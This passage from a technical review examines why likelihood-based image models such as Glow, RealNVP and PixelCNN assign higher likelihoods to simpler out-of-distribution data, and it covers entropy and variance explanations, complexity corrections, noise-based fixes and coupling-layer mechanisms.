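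Ardizzone and colleagues also trained their flow with no reward for matching images to labels, and it reached 4.80 bits per dimension, almost the same as the 4.81 of the version trained on labelled likelihood. They attribute the low accuracy to likelihood training pulling each image's latent code towards the centre of its own class without pushing it away from the other centres. The centres then tend to drift together, and the flow ends up modelling the images as one group.

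The score-based model achieved both a better likelihood than Glow and an accuracy close to the 95.4% of a conventional classifier that Zimmermann and colleagues used as a baseline. The training reward for learning classes is just as small for this model as for the others, but it was enough for the model to classify well. The other models' low accuracies therefore reflect their architectures as well as the training objective.

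### A wrong label barely lowers the likelihood

One might hope that a model with high accuracy would at least give a low likelihood to an image paired with the wrong label. Fetaya and colleagues explain why this does not happen. For the correct class to have a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough that its log-likelihood exceeds that of every other class by

log C + log((1 − δ)/δ).

With ten classes and δ = 0.00001, they give this margin as "about 6", which is a base-10 logarithm. In nats it is 13.8. At 3.54 bits per dimension, the image's log-likelihood is around −7,500 nats.

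The margin is also tiny compared with the variation between images. When Fetaya and colleagues set a detection threshold of 4 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, only 78.6% of real test images passed. More than a fifth of the images were therefore at least 0.46 bits per dimension (about 980 nats per image) worse than the average. If the log-likelihoods are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 1,200 nats, and lowering them all by 13.8 nats would give an AUROC of 0.503 for telling wrongly labelled images from correctly labelled ones.

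A wrong label would be noticeable only if the gap between its log-likelihood and the correct label's were closer to 1,000 nats. A model with such a gap would assign the wrong class a probability of about 10^−434, which would be unjustifiably confident for a classifier with 84% accuracy. Histograms of the test images' likelihoods under the correct class and the most likely wrong class confirmed that the gap was much smaller than the variation between images.

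Classification still works because it compares the likelihoods of the same image under different classes, so everything the classes share cancels. A threshold on p(x) involves no such comparison, so the shared part remains. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues relied on this cancellation when they turned diffusion models into classifiers. They estimated each likelihood by adding random noise to the image and measuring how well the network predicted the noise. The prediction error varied so much with the noise drawn that even thousands of separate draws did not reliably distinguish the classes. The difference in error between two labels was much more stable when both used the same noise. With this method, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classified 79.1% of its images correctly.

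### Digits on photographs

Knowing an image's class leaves much more uncertainty in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST. If a digit is a 1, the average of all training 1s predicts most of its pixels well. But a model that knows a photograph shows a cat still has to predict where the cat is, how it is sitting and what is behind it. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was harder for their models because of this variety within each class, rather than because of the number of pixels or the use of photographs as such.

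They tested this idea with the digits on photographic backgrounds described earlier, using three versions that differed only in how strongly the backgrounds were blurred. Blurring removes fine detail, which makes a pixel easier to predict from its neighbours. The last column of the table divides log₂ 10 by the bits per image, assuming 1,024 dimensions for all the digit images.

| Data | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Largest possible share of class information |
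|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black background | 99% | 1.10 | 0.29% |
| Strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 | 0.19% |
| Slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 | 0.10% |
| Unblurred photographs | 98% | 4.58 | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 | 0.03% |

All these models were trained with the extra classification loss, so the accuracies show that the digits remained readable, but not whether a model trained by likelihood alone would have learned to read them.

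For the blending test described earlier, the researchers used pairs of real images that the model classified correctly and that passed the detection threshold. They varied the proportions of the two:

x_α = α x_1 + (1 − α) x_0, with α between 0 and 1.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blends form a path from one image to the other. On MNIST, where the threshold accepted every real test digit, only 0.5% of 1,487 such paths stayed above it at all 100 blends tested. On CIFAR-10, where the threshold rejected 21.4% of real test photographs, all 1,179 paths stayed above it at every blend.

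Blends also scored too high when the digits had unblurred photographic backgrounds. This is good evidence that variety unrelated to class can cause the failure. It is weaker evidence that the small share of class information is the cause, because blending also lowers the variance of the backgrounds.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the blending test on 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images with their score-based model, which assigned the blends lower likelihoods than the real images. Blending lowers the variance in their test too, so neither lower variance nor the small share of class information makes the failure unavoidable.

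### What the bound leaves open for new classes

The log C bound limits how much a label can add when the image belongs to one of the known classes, but it does not limit how unlikely a model can make an image from a new class. This is a serious objection to using the bound to explain failed OOD detection.

Suppose that images have 100 black-or-white pixels and that the training data consist of ten fixed patterns, one per class. The label carries 3.3 bits, as on CIFAR-10. A perfect model gives each pattern a probability of 1/10 and any other pattern a probability of zero, so it detects every new class. A model that treats the pixels as independent fair coin flips gives every pattern, old or new, a probability of 2^−100, so it detects no new classes. The perfect model's training loss is 97 bits per image lower, so in this example learning the patterns reduces the loss by far more than the log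 C bound suggests.

In photographs, learning what objects look like probably also improves the log-likelihood by more than 3.3 bits, but this is still a small part of the total. Salimans and colleagues trained versions of PixelCNN++ that predicted each pixel from only a small area around it. A version limited to the nearest 8 rows above and 7 pixels to the left produced samples with no overall structure, yet it reached 3.03 bits per dimension, compared with 2.92 for the full model. The difference is about 340 bits per image, or 4% of the total. Object shapes can account for only part of it, since the networks also differed in other ways.

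The mixture argument also applies to new classes. Suppose that a model of CIFAR-10 reserves 1% of its probability for images of house numbers. The likelihood of every CIFAR-10 image falls by 1%, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.01 nats. The log-likelihood of a house number image is only 4.6 nats lower than it would be under a model trained specially for house numbers. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore does almost nothing to remove the house numbers, because making them practically impossible would improve the fit by only 0.01 nats.

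In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) tested whether flows can separate two datasets by likelihood. Flows trained explicitly to do this could give one dataset a high likelihood and the other a low one, but flows trained with ordinary maximum likelihood did not learn to. Kirichenko et al. note that any imperfect model places some probability outside the training data, and that this probability can be moved elsewhere without changing the training objective. Where it ends up depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

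Training a flow to tell the known classes apart does not solve the problem either. Ardizzone and colleagues tested their flows on downscaled ImageNet photographs, using a score that flags unusually low or high likelihoods. The AUROC was 0.56 for the flow trained without a classification objective and 0.55 for the one that classified with 89.7% accuracy. Averaged over four kinds of OOD data, the AUROC was 0.75 for the first flow and 0.69 for the second.

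## Why simpler data score higher than the training data

A photo of a house number on a plain wall is easier to predict, pixel by pixel, than a photo of a horse in a field. A likelihood model therefore tends to give the house number a higher score, even if it was trained only on photos of animals and vehicles.

### How large the reversal is

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, then measured the bits per dimension of several kinds of image. Fewer bits per dimension means a higher likelihood.

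| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Simpler dataset (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Constant image (grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The log-likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, it is 1.125 bits per dimension, or about 880 bits per image. The histograms show the SVHN and MNIST images shifted as a group towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images cannot explain the gaps.

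The constant images scored highest. A uniformly grey image takes about 1,800 bits to encode under the CIFAR-10 model, compared with about 10,600 for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Random pixels took more than the 8 bits per dimension that a uniform distribution over pixel values would need, so a likelihood threshold catches pure noise but fails on data that are simpler than the training data.

Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A Glow model trained on CelebA assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. RealNVP gave the same result as Glow, and so did a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder on the two pairs in the table, so the cause cannot be specific to flows.

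The effect occurs in only one direction, so unfamiliarity alone does not raise the likelihood. Glow trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST.

### Chance, overtraining and the volume term

Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different starting points to test whether an unlucky training run had placed too much probability on SVHN's house numbers. Averaging the models' likelihoods barely changed the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. SVHN scored higher throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

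They then looked at the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood separately. The first is the log density of the latent code, and SVHN scored slightly lower on it than CIFAR-10, as out-of-distribution data should. The second is the volume term, the log-determinant that corrects for the flow's stretching and squeezing of space. SVHN scored much higher on this term, by more than enough to offset its lower score on the first.

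The volume term seemed a likely cause of the reversal because it favors flows that stretch space around the training data and so react strongly to small changes in the input. Researchers usually train networks to do the opposite. To test this explanation, Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift values but do not scale them. Its volume term depends only on the network's weights and is the same for every image, so it cannot affect the ranking. SVHN still scored higher than CIFAR-10, so the reversal does not require the volume term, even though that term accounts for it in an ordinary Glow model.

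Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, studied how the latent density and the volume term change with image simplicity. They simplified CIFAR-10 images by averaging neighbouring pixels, made others more complex by adding noise, and passed them all through five kinds of flow. Simpler images had latent codes nearer the centre of the distribution, where the density is highest, and a higher volume term in the flows where that term can vary. Osada and colleagues suggest that SVHN's unfamiliarity moves its codes away from the centre while its simplicity moves them closer, which would explain why its latent density is only slightly below that of CIFAR-10.

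### The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried to predict the reversal from the data alone. Let P be the familiar data, Q the OOD data and p(x) the model's density. Near a chosen point x_0, a second-order expansion approximates the log-likelihood as

log p(x) ≈ log p(x_0) + gᵀ(x − x_0) + ½ (x − x_0)ᵀ H (x − x_0),

where g holds the first derivatives of log p at x_0 and H the second derivatives. Averaging this over each dataset and subtracting gives

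E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ gᵀ(E_Q[x] − E_P[x]) + ½ Tr{H (Σ_Q − Σ_P)}.

Here Σ_P and Σ_Q contain the average squared deviations from x_0 and the cross-products between dimensions, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. If both datasets have mean x_0, the first term is zero and Σ_P and Σ_Q are ordinary covariance matrices.

What remains depends on H, which is simple for the constant-volume flow. The volume term never changes, so it contributes nothing. With Gaussian latent codes of variance σ², the derivation gives each diagonal entry of H as −α_c²/σ², where α_c is a number computed from the network's weights for colour channel c. If the covariance matrices are diagonal, the gap becomes

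E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ (1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_P,c − V_Q,c),

where V is the variance summed over all pixels of a channel. For CIFAR-10 the three sums are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1, and for SVHN they are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. Every difference is positive and squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights. This would explain why five separately trained models agreed. The sign would also stay the same for any other latent density that is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, as the Laplace and logistic densities do.

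The formula is exact in the earlier Gaussian example because the log density there is quadratic. All the diagonal entries of H are −1, and g is zero at x_0 = 0, so the formula gives the same 150-nat gain from the shared dimensions and 20-nat loss from the informative ones as before.

A model trained on ImageNet, which has the largest pixel variance of the datasets compared, assigns higher likelihoods to images from the CIFAR sets and SVHN than to ImageNet images. This fits the explanation, since those datasets have smaller variances. So does the finding that moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers the variance, raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

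However, the analysis relies on strong assumptions. The expansion holds only near x_0, and few photographs are close to the average photograph. The assumption of equal means is roughly right, since the average values of a given pixel differ by less than 38 on the 256-step scale. The assumption of diagonal covariance matrices is clearly false for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. The derivation also keeps only the convolution weights in the derivatives, although a neural network computes the shifts in the coupling layers from other pixels. It covers only constant-volume flows, but the reversal also occurs in ordinary Glow models, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. Osada and colleagues object that the analysis ignores considerable differences between datasets in the latent density and the volume term.

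How well each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours fits the noise and greying experiments better than raw variance does. In the earlier noise experiment, slight noise pushed SVHN's likelihood below CIFAR-10's while hardly changing SVHN's variance, which is hard to reconcile with variance as the cause. The greying test cannot distinguish the two explanations, because halving an image's contrast also halves the error in predicting each pixel from its neighbours.

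### Splitting the likelihood into entropy and mismatch

The entropy of a distribution, H(Q), is the average of −log q(x) over its own samples, where q is its true density. It is low when samples are predictable. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from an identity that takes one line to derive:

E_Q[log p(x)] = E_Q[log q(x)] − E_Q[log (q(x)/p(x))] = −H(Q) − KL(Q, p).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the model p fits the data Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. An OOD dataset can therefore score well in spite of a poor fit if its entropy is low enough. Writing the same identity for the familiar data P and subtracting gives

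E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] = [H(P) − H(Q)] − [KL(Q, p) − KL(P, p)].

If the model is perfect, KL(P, p) is zero. The OOD data then have the higher average score exactly when the entropy difference H(P) − H(Q) is larger than KL(Q, p). The identity holds without any assumption about means, correlations or the type of model.

In the Gaussian example, each dimension has an entropy of ½ log(2πeσ²). Lowering the variance of 3,000 dimensions from 1 to 0.9 reduces the total entropy by 1,500 × log(1/0.9), or 158 nats. The ten shifted dimensions add 20 nats to the KL penalty, and the variance mismatch adds ½(0.9 − 1 − log 0.9) per shared dimension, or 8 nats across all 3,000. The net advantage is 158 − 28 = 130 nats, as before. Without the change in variance, the entropies are equal and only the 20-nat penalty remains, as in the original dilution example.

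Nalisnick and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of both terms for images. Glow needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN when trained on SVHN, and 1.262 for MNIST when trained on MNIST. These figures approximate the entropies of the two datasets, but they are somewhat too high because no model fits perfectly. The same is true of the figures used for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST.

| Familiar / OOD data | Entropy advantage of OOD data | KL penalty | Net advantage |
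|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.407 | 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332 | 1.075 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 2.958 − 1.262 = 1.696 | 1.833 − 1.262 = 0.571 | 1.125 |

The CIFAR-10 model penalises images of house numbers by roughly 1,000 bits each for being unfamiliar. But these images are also about 4,300 bits simpler than the CIFAR-10 images, so they still score higher.

Both datasets have ten classes, so by the log C bound, class information can account for at most 3.3 of the 4,300 bits of this entropy advantage. The rest is variation within classes.

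The identity concerns averages, and a higher average does not guarantee that most OOD images score higher than most familiar ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem address this with Chebyshev's inequality. Take a random OOD input and a random familiar one, and subtract the familiar input's log-likelihood from the OOD input's. If this difference has positive mean μ and variance σ², the OOD input scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, μ is 130 nats and σ is about 53, so the probability is at least 84%, and its true value is above 99%.

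Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's argument is theoretical. They ran no experiments, and they note that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. The identity also does not explain why the KL penalty is so small. If photographs and house numbers never overlapped, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers zero probability, and the penalty would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that this does not happen in practice and that imperfect models may be part of the problem.

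### Correcting the score with a file size

Compressed size is a practical measure of simplicity. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, point out that the higher likelihood of simpler data is useful for compression, since a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 can store SVHN images in fewer bits per dimension (2.13) than CIFAR-10 images (3.12).

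In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues tested how closely likelihood follows simplicity by scoring twelve image sets with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters, MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN. Photographs scored lower, and random noise scored lowest.

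A more controlled test averaged random noise over blocks of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and so on up to the whole 32 × 32 image, then enlarged each result to the original size. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. Averaging over larger blocks removes detail, which makes the image more predictable, but it also lowers the variance, so the test does not separate the two effects.

When every image was compressed with standard lossless image formats, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. File size alone, which requires no training on the data, also reproduced the best-known failure. It separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.077, compared with 0.083 for the likelihood of Glow, a trained flow.

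Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x),

where D is the number of dimensions and a higher S means a more suspicious image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.3 as a compressed file, so S is −0.8. A house number takes 2.4 and 2.7, so S is −0.3. The house number has the higher likelihood but also the more suspicious score, because the model saves less on it relative to a general-purpose compressor.

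The table shows AUROC before and after the correction, using the compression format FLIF and models trained on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs from 200 classes.

| OOD data | Glow | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | < 0.01 | 1.00 | < 0.01 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
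| TinyImageNet | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The correction fixed the reversals but helped much less with near-OOD data. The 0.74 for CIFAR-100 is also partly an artefact. Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from training images, so the last row compares training images with unseen images of the same kind. An ideal detector would get 0.5, but corrected Glow got 0.62, which suggests that it partly detects whether an image was in the training set. PixelCNN++ shows almost none of this effect, and it barely distinguishes CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

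The entropy identity explains both the success and its limits. A compressor implicitly assigns each image a probability c(x) of 2 to the power of minus its file size. For any dataset Q, the average of S, apart from the division by D, is

[H(Q) + KL(Q, p)] − [H(Q) + KL(Q, c)] = KL(Q, p) − KL(Q, c).

The entropy cancels, but the compressor's own mismatch with Q remains, so the result depends on the compressor. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues also report that the AUROC on SVHN rose with model size, from 0.765 for the smallest Glow model to 0.950 for the largest. They label these SVHN results as PNG, but 0.950 equals their FLIF result and they give 0.787 for PNG elsewhere, so a change of compressor may explain most of the improvement.

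The correction can also make detection worse when the training data are the simpler set. Images like the training data then already score higher because of their low entropy, and subtracting the file size removes this advantage. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the corrected score with PNG and two flows. The correction lowered the AUROC of Glow from 0.99 to 0.53 when it was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. It lowered the AUROC of ResFlow, a flow built from residual layers, from 0.98 to 0.34 when it was trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST. Each flow got only slightly worse on the pair where the other failed, so the failures are hard to predict.

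Osada and colleagues had already found cases where the corrected score failed, and concluded that adding a complexity term to the likelihood is not enough. They instead treat the latent log density and the compressed size as two separate measurements, fit a Gaussian mixture model to these pairs on the training data, and flag inputs with unusual combinations. This method detected all the OOD datasets in their evaluation. In Kim and Yoon's tests with ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 0.89 on SVHN but only 0.41 on CelebA.

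### Raising the entropy of unfamiliar inputs

If simple OOD images score too high because their entropy is low, adding noise to them should lower their scores. Kim and Yoon first tested this using knowledge of which images were OOD, adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images but not to the in-distribution ones. The AUROC of Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01, or 2.6 steps on the 256-step brightness scale.

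They support this with a lower bound. If Q′ is the OOD data after adding noise of variance σ² to each of d dimensions, then

H(Q′) ≥ (d/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²).

The familiar data's average log-likelihood exceeds that of Q′ by at least this bound minus both H(P) and the model's misfit, KL(P, p). More noise raises the bound, so enough noise guarantees that the familiar data score higher on average.

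In the Gaussian example, adding noise of variance 0.1 to the OOD inputs restores their shared dimensions to variance 1. This removes the reversal, but the AUROC rises only to 0.64 because the shared dimensions still dilute the signal. Noise of variance 0.2 raises the AUROC above 0.99, but the score then mostly detects the added noise, and it would flag in-distribution inputs just as readily if they had the same noise.

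In practice, we don't know in advance which images to add noise to. Kim and Yoon therefore use a separate image classifier, ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet. They compute its features for each test image and find the highest cosine similarity, λ, to the features of any training image. They then add noise with standard deviation α(1 − λ) to the test image. With α = 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.04 for an image with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6. The final score is the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image.

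In another version, the flow received Gaussian noise instead of the image. The similarity again set the strength of the noise, this time with α = 0.1. The table gives AUROCs for ResFlow.

| Familiar / OOD data | Likelihood alone | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
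| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

FashionMNIST and MNIST show no reversal here, unlike in the earlier experiments. Kim and Yoon resized these images to 32 × 32 and copied them into three colour channels, and they also used a different flow, so either change could explain the difference.

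Kim and Yoon conclude from the noise-only run that a flow's likelihoods depend more on entropy than on meaning. The likelihood does fall steadily as the noise gets stronger. But the similarity sets the noise level, so ranking inputs by the likelihood of the noise is nearly the same as ranking them by similarity. The flow adds nothing to the detection, and similarity alone did at least as well on every pair in the table. Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method does better on these data.

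One experiment tested whether the flow can contribute when similarity is less reliable by replacing the real similarities with random numbers that were only slightly higher for familiar images. For a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, these numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.76, and the likelihood of the noisy images gave 0.82. But the likelihood of the original images gives 0.997 on this pair, so the noise removed most of the existing signal.

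On MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption, the method did slightly better than similarity for changes such as brightness and fog, and slightly worse for most geometric changes such as rescaling. The differences never exceeded about 0.02. The ten dataset pairs in the main comparison did not include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Those two sets have similar entropies, and raising the entropy of one would have to rely even more on the similarity measure.

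### Why reversal is rare in tables of measurements

Kim and colleagues found that reversal is rare in tabular data with few dimensions. They also propose a definition of reversal that does not depend on a low AUROC alone, because a low AUROC may only mean that the dataset is hard for every method.

Under this definition, a failure is counterintuitive if more than a chosen share of other detectors beat the likelihood and each of them does so by more than a chosen margin. CIFAR-10 against SVHN qualifies, because Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.064 in one earlier study and several other detectors had AUROCs above 0.9. None of the 47 tabular datasets qualified when the share was set at 8 of 13 detectors or higher and the margin between 0.3 and 0.6. The second condition is strict. If the likelihood scored 0.10 on a dataset and a single other detector scored 0.15, that dataset would not count,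 even if the remaining detectors scored much higher.

Kim and colleagues also credit the weaker correlation between features. They measure this through intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a typical point. One estimator gives 11 for CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of its 3,072 dimensions, and 17 for a table of simulated waveforms, or 81% of its 21 dimensions. Among the tabular datasets on which the flow ranked third or lower, the ratio of intrinsic dimension to total dimensions was below 0.2 for 44% and below 0.5 for 84%. These figures suggest that the flow does worse when the ratio is low, but testing this would require comparing them with the ratios for datasets on which the flow did well.

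Flows can also have difficulty with tables that have many features. The widest dataset in the benchmark, on internet advertisements, has 1,555 features. After the researchers reduced these to 500 components, the flow's AUROC was 0.82, and dropping a tenth of those components raised it to 0.86. Dropping the same components made a rival method slightly worse. Kim and colleagues exclude raw genomic tables from their conclusion because these can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features.

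Kim and colleagues also shrank images before training Glow on them, which removes fine detail along with dimensions. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.07 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.36 at 16 × 16 and 0.45 at 8 × 8. For CelebA against SVHN, it rose from 0.15 to 0.31 and then 0.70, so the reversal disappeared. When SVHN was the training set and CelebA the OOD data, the AUROC also rose, from 0.985 to 0.998, although the theory about dimensions predicts a fall. They attribute the results to the resizing method, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike and so removes more entropy from detailed images than from plain ones.

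## What image models learn that applies to any image

The entropy argument does not explain why the mismatch between a model trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers reduces their likelihood so little. A likely reason is that most of what the model learns from photographs of animals and vehicles, such as how closely a pixel resembles its neighbours, is also true of house numbers.

### Predicting hidden pixels from visible ones

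In the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow, a mask determines which pixels a layer changes (x_change) and which it copies unchanged (x_id). Kirichenko and colleagues write the layer as

y_id = x_id

y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id)).

A neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s from x_id alone, so the pixels in x_change are hidden from it. The volume term adds the sum of all the s values to the image's log-likelihood, so training favours large s. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains of the hidden pixels after the shift, which moves the latent code away from zero and lowers its Gaussian density. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only if x_change + t is close to zero, which means −t must predict the hidden pixels well.

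Suppose a layer's output is the latent code and one hidden pixel has a value of 0.50. If the network predicts 0.51, the error is 0.01. Scaling the error by 100 gives a code of size 1, whose log density is −1.42, and the scaling adds log 100, or 4.61, so the pixel contributes 3.19 nats. If the network predicts 0.60, the error is 0.1, the best scale is 10, and the pixel contributes 0.88 nats. Scaling this larger error by 100 would give −46 nats, so the scale s has to match the accuracy of the prediction.

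The usual masks make hidden pixels easy to predict. A checkerboard mask hides every other pixel, so each hidden pixel has visible ones on all sides. Other layers first split the image into four smaller copies, each made of every second pixel in both directions, and then hide some of the copies, but a hidden pixel still has close neighbours in the visible ones.

The resulting rules also work on unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on FashionMNIST and plotted s and −t for an MNIST digit. The network predicted the digit's hidden pixels well, although it had trained only on clothing. The values of s were largest in the background and in patches of a single colour, where the network could predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black. A RealNVP trained on ImageNet predicted the hidden pixels of CelebA faces just as well in its first layers. An image with more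 plain areas has more pixels with tiny prediction errors, and therefore a higher likelihood.

The flows do learn some things specific to their training data. Kirichenko and colleagues fed images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects to a RealNVP trained on CelebA, then randomly replaced the part of the latent code that corresponds to a 10 × 10 square in the centre. When they ran the flow backwards, a face appeared in the square and the rest of each image was almost unchanged. The model had learned about faces, but this had little effect on the likelihood ranking. The AUROC for CelebA against SVHN was 0.06.

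### Passing information from layer to layer

Flows can also predict hidden pixels that have no visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST with horizontal masks, which hide the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly from the top half. The second layer predicted the top half from the bottom half almost perfectly, and the third layer predicted the bottom half equally well.

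The second and third layers were just as accurate on MNIST digits, though a network trained on clothing cannot predict the top of a 7 from its bottom alone. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that when the first layer changes the bottom half, it also encodes information about the top half there, which the second layer then decodes. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

For example, the first layer could add ten times the value of a top pixel to a bottom pixel. Dividing the new bottom pixel by ten would then give the top pixel's value, with an error of a tenth of the bottom pixel's original value. This works regardless of what the image shows.

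Such a mechanism can raise the likelihood of all structured images at once, because they fill a tiny part of the space of pixel arrays. It can't do this for every possible image, since a density has to integrate to one. Random noise then gets a very low likelihood, as in the earlier tests with Glow.

The horizontal masks made co-adaptation easy to see. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that it also happens with ordinary masks.

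### Blocking the shortcuts

If these two mechanisms contribute to the reversal, blocking them should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with three RealNVP models of the same size, each with eight coupling layers and a different mask. The third mask, which they call a cycle-mask, divides the image into quadrants. Each layer changes one quadrant using only the previous quadrant, so information about a quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help predict that same quadrant.

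| Mask | Pixels used for prediction | FashionMNIST model tested on MNIST | CelebA model tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | adjacent pixels | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal | the other half | MNIST higher, but by less | SVHN higher, but by less |
| Cycle | the previous quadrant | FashionMNIST higher | SVHN slightly higher |

They also restricted the network that computes s and t by inserting a bottleneck, a pair of layers that compresses the network's features to l numbers and then expands them again. When l is small, the network cannot copy fine detail from the visible pixels to its prediction.

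With bottlenecks of size 100, 50 and 10, models trained on FashionMNIST gave clothing higher likelihoods than MNIST digits, though the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped most at 100. Shrinking the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits but barely changed that of clothing. At size 10, the network could no longer predict the hidden parts of a digit accurately, and in the middle layers its predictions for digits looked like clothing. In models trained on CelebA, bottlenecks of size 150, 80 and 30 narrowed the likelihood gap between SVHN and CelebA, but SVHN still scored slightly higher.

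These experiments are better evidence than the plots of s and t because they change the suspected cause, and the ranking moves in the predicted direction. They do not isolate that cause completely, because the bottleneck layers are fully connected and the original network was convolutional, so both the network's capacity and its structure changed. The remaining reversal on CelebA would also follow from the entropy argument if house numbers are so much simpler than faces that even a larger misfit penalty cannot offset the difference.

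### What the training objective leaves open

Flows have the capacity to separate two datasets, as noted earlier. To show this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to maximize

average of log p(x) over familiar images − average of log p(x) over OOD images with log p(x) > c.

The threshold c stops training from lowering the OOD likelihoods indefinitely. The flow had the same architecture as the ordinary models, and it clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset of the pair it was trained to assign higher likelihood.

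A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so what it learned did not carry over to other datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which a PixelCNN learned to give low likelihoods to 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures. That model gave CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods than every other benchmark dataset. The variety of the OOD examples may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different types of model.

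Ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't include the second term, and Kirichenko and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood leaves the likelihood of OOD images undetermined. Let p be any density with an upper bound, and take a finite training set and a finite set of OOD images. Then for any number c, however large, there is another density p′ that equals p at every training image and is at least c at every OOD image.

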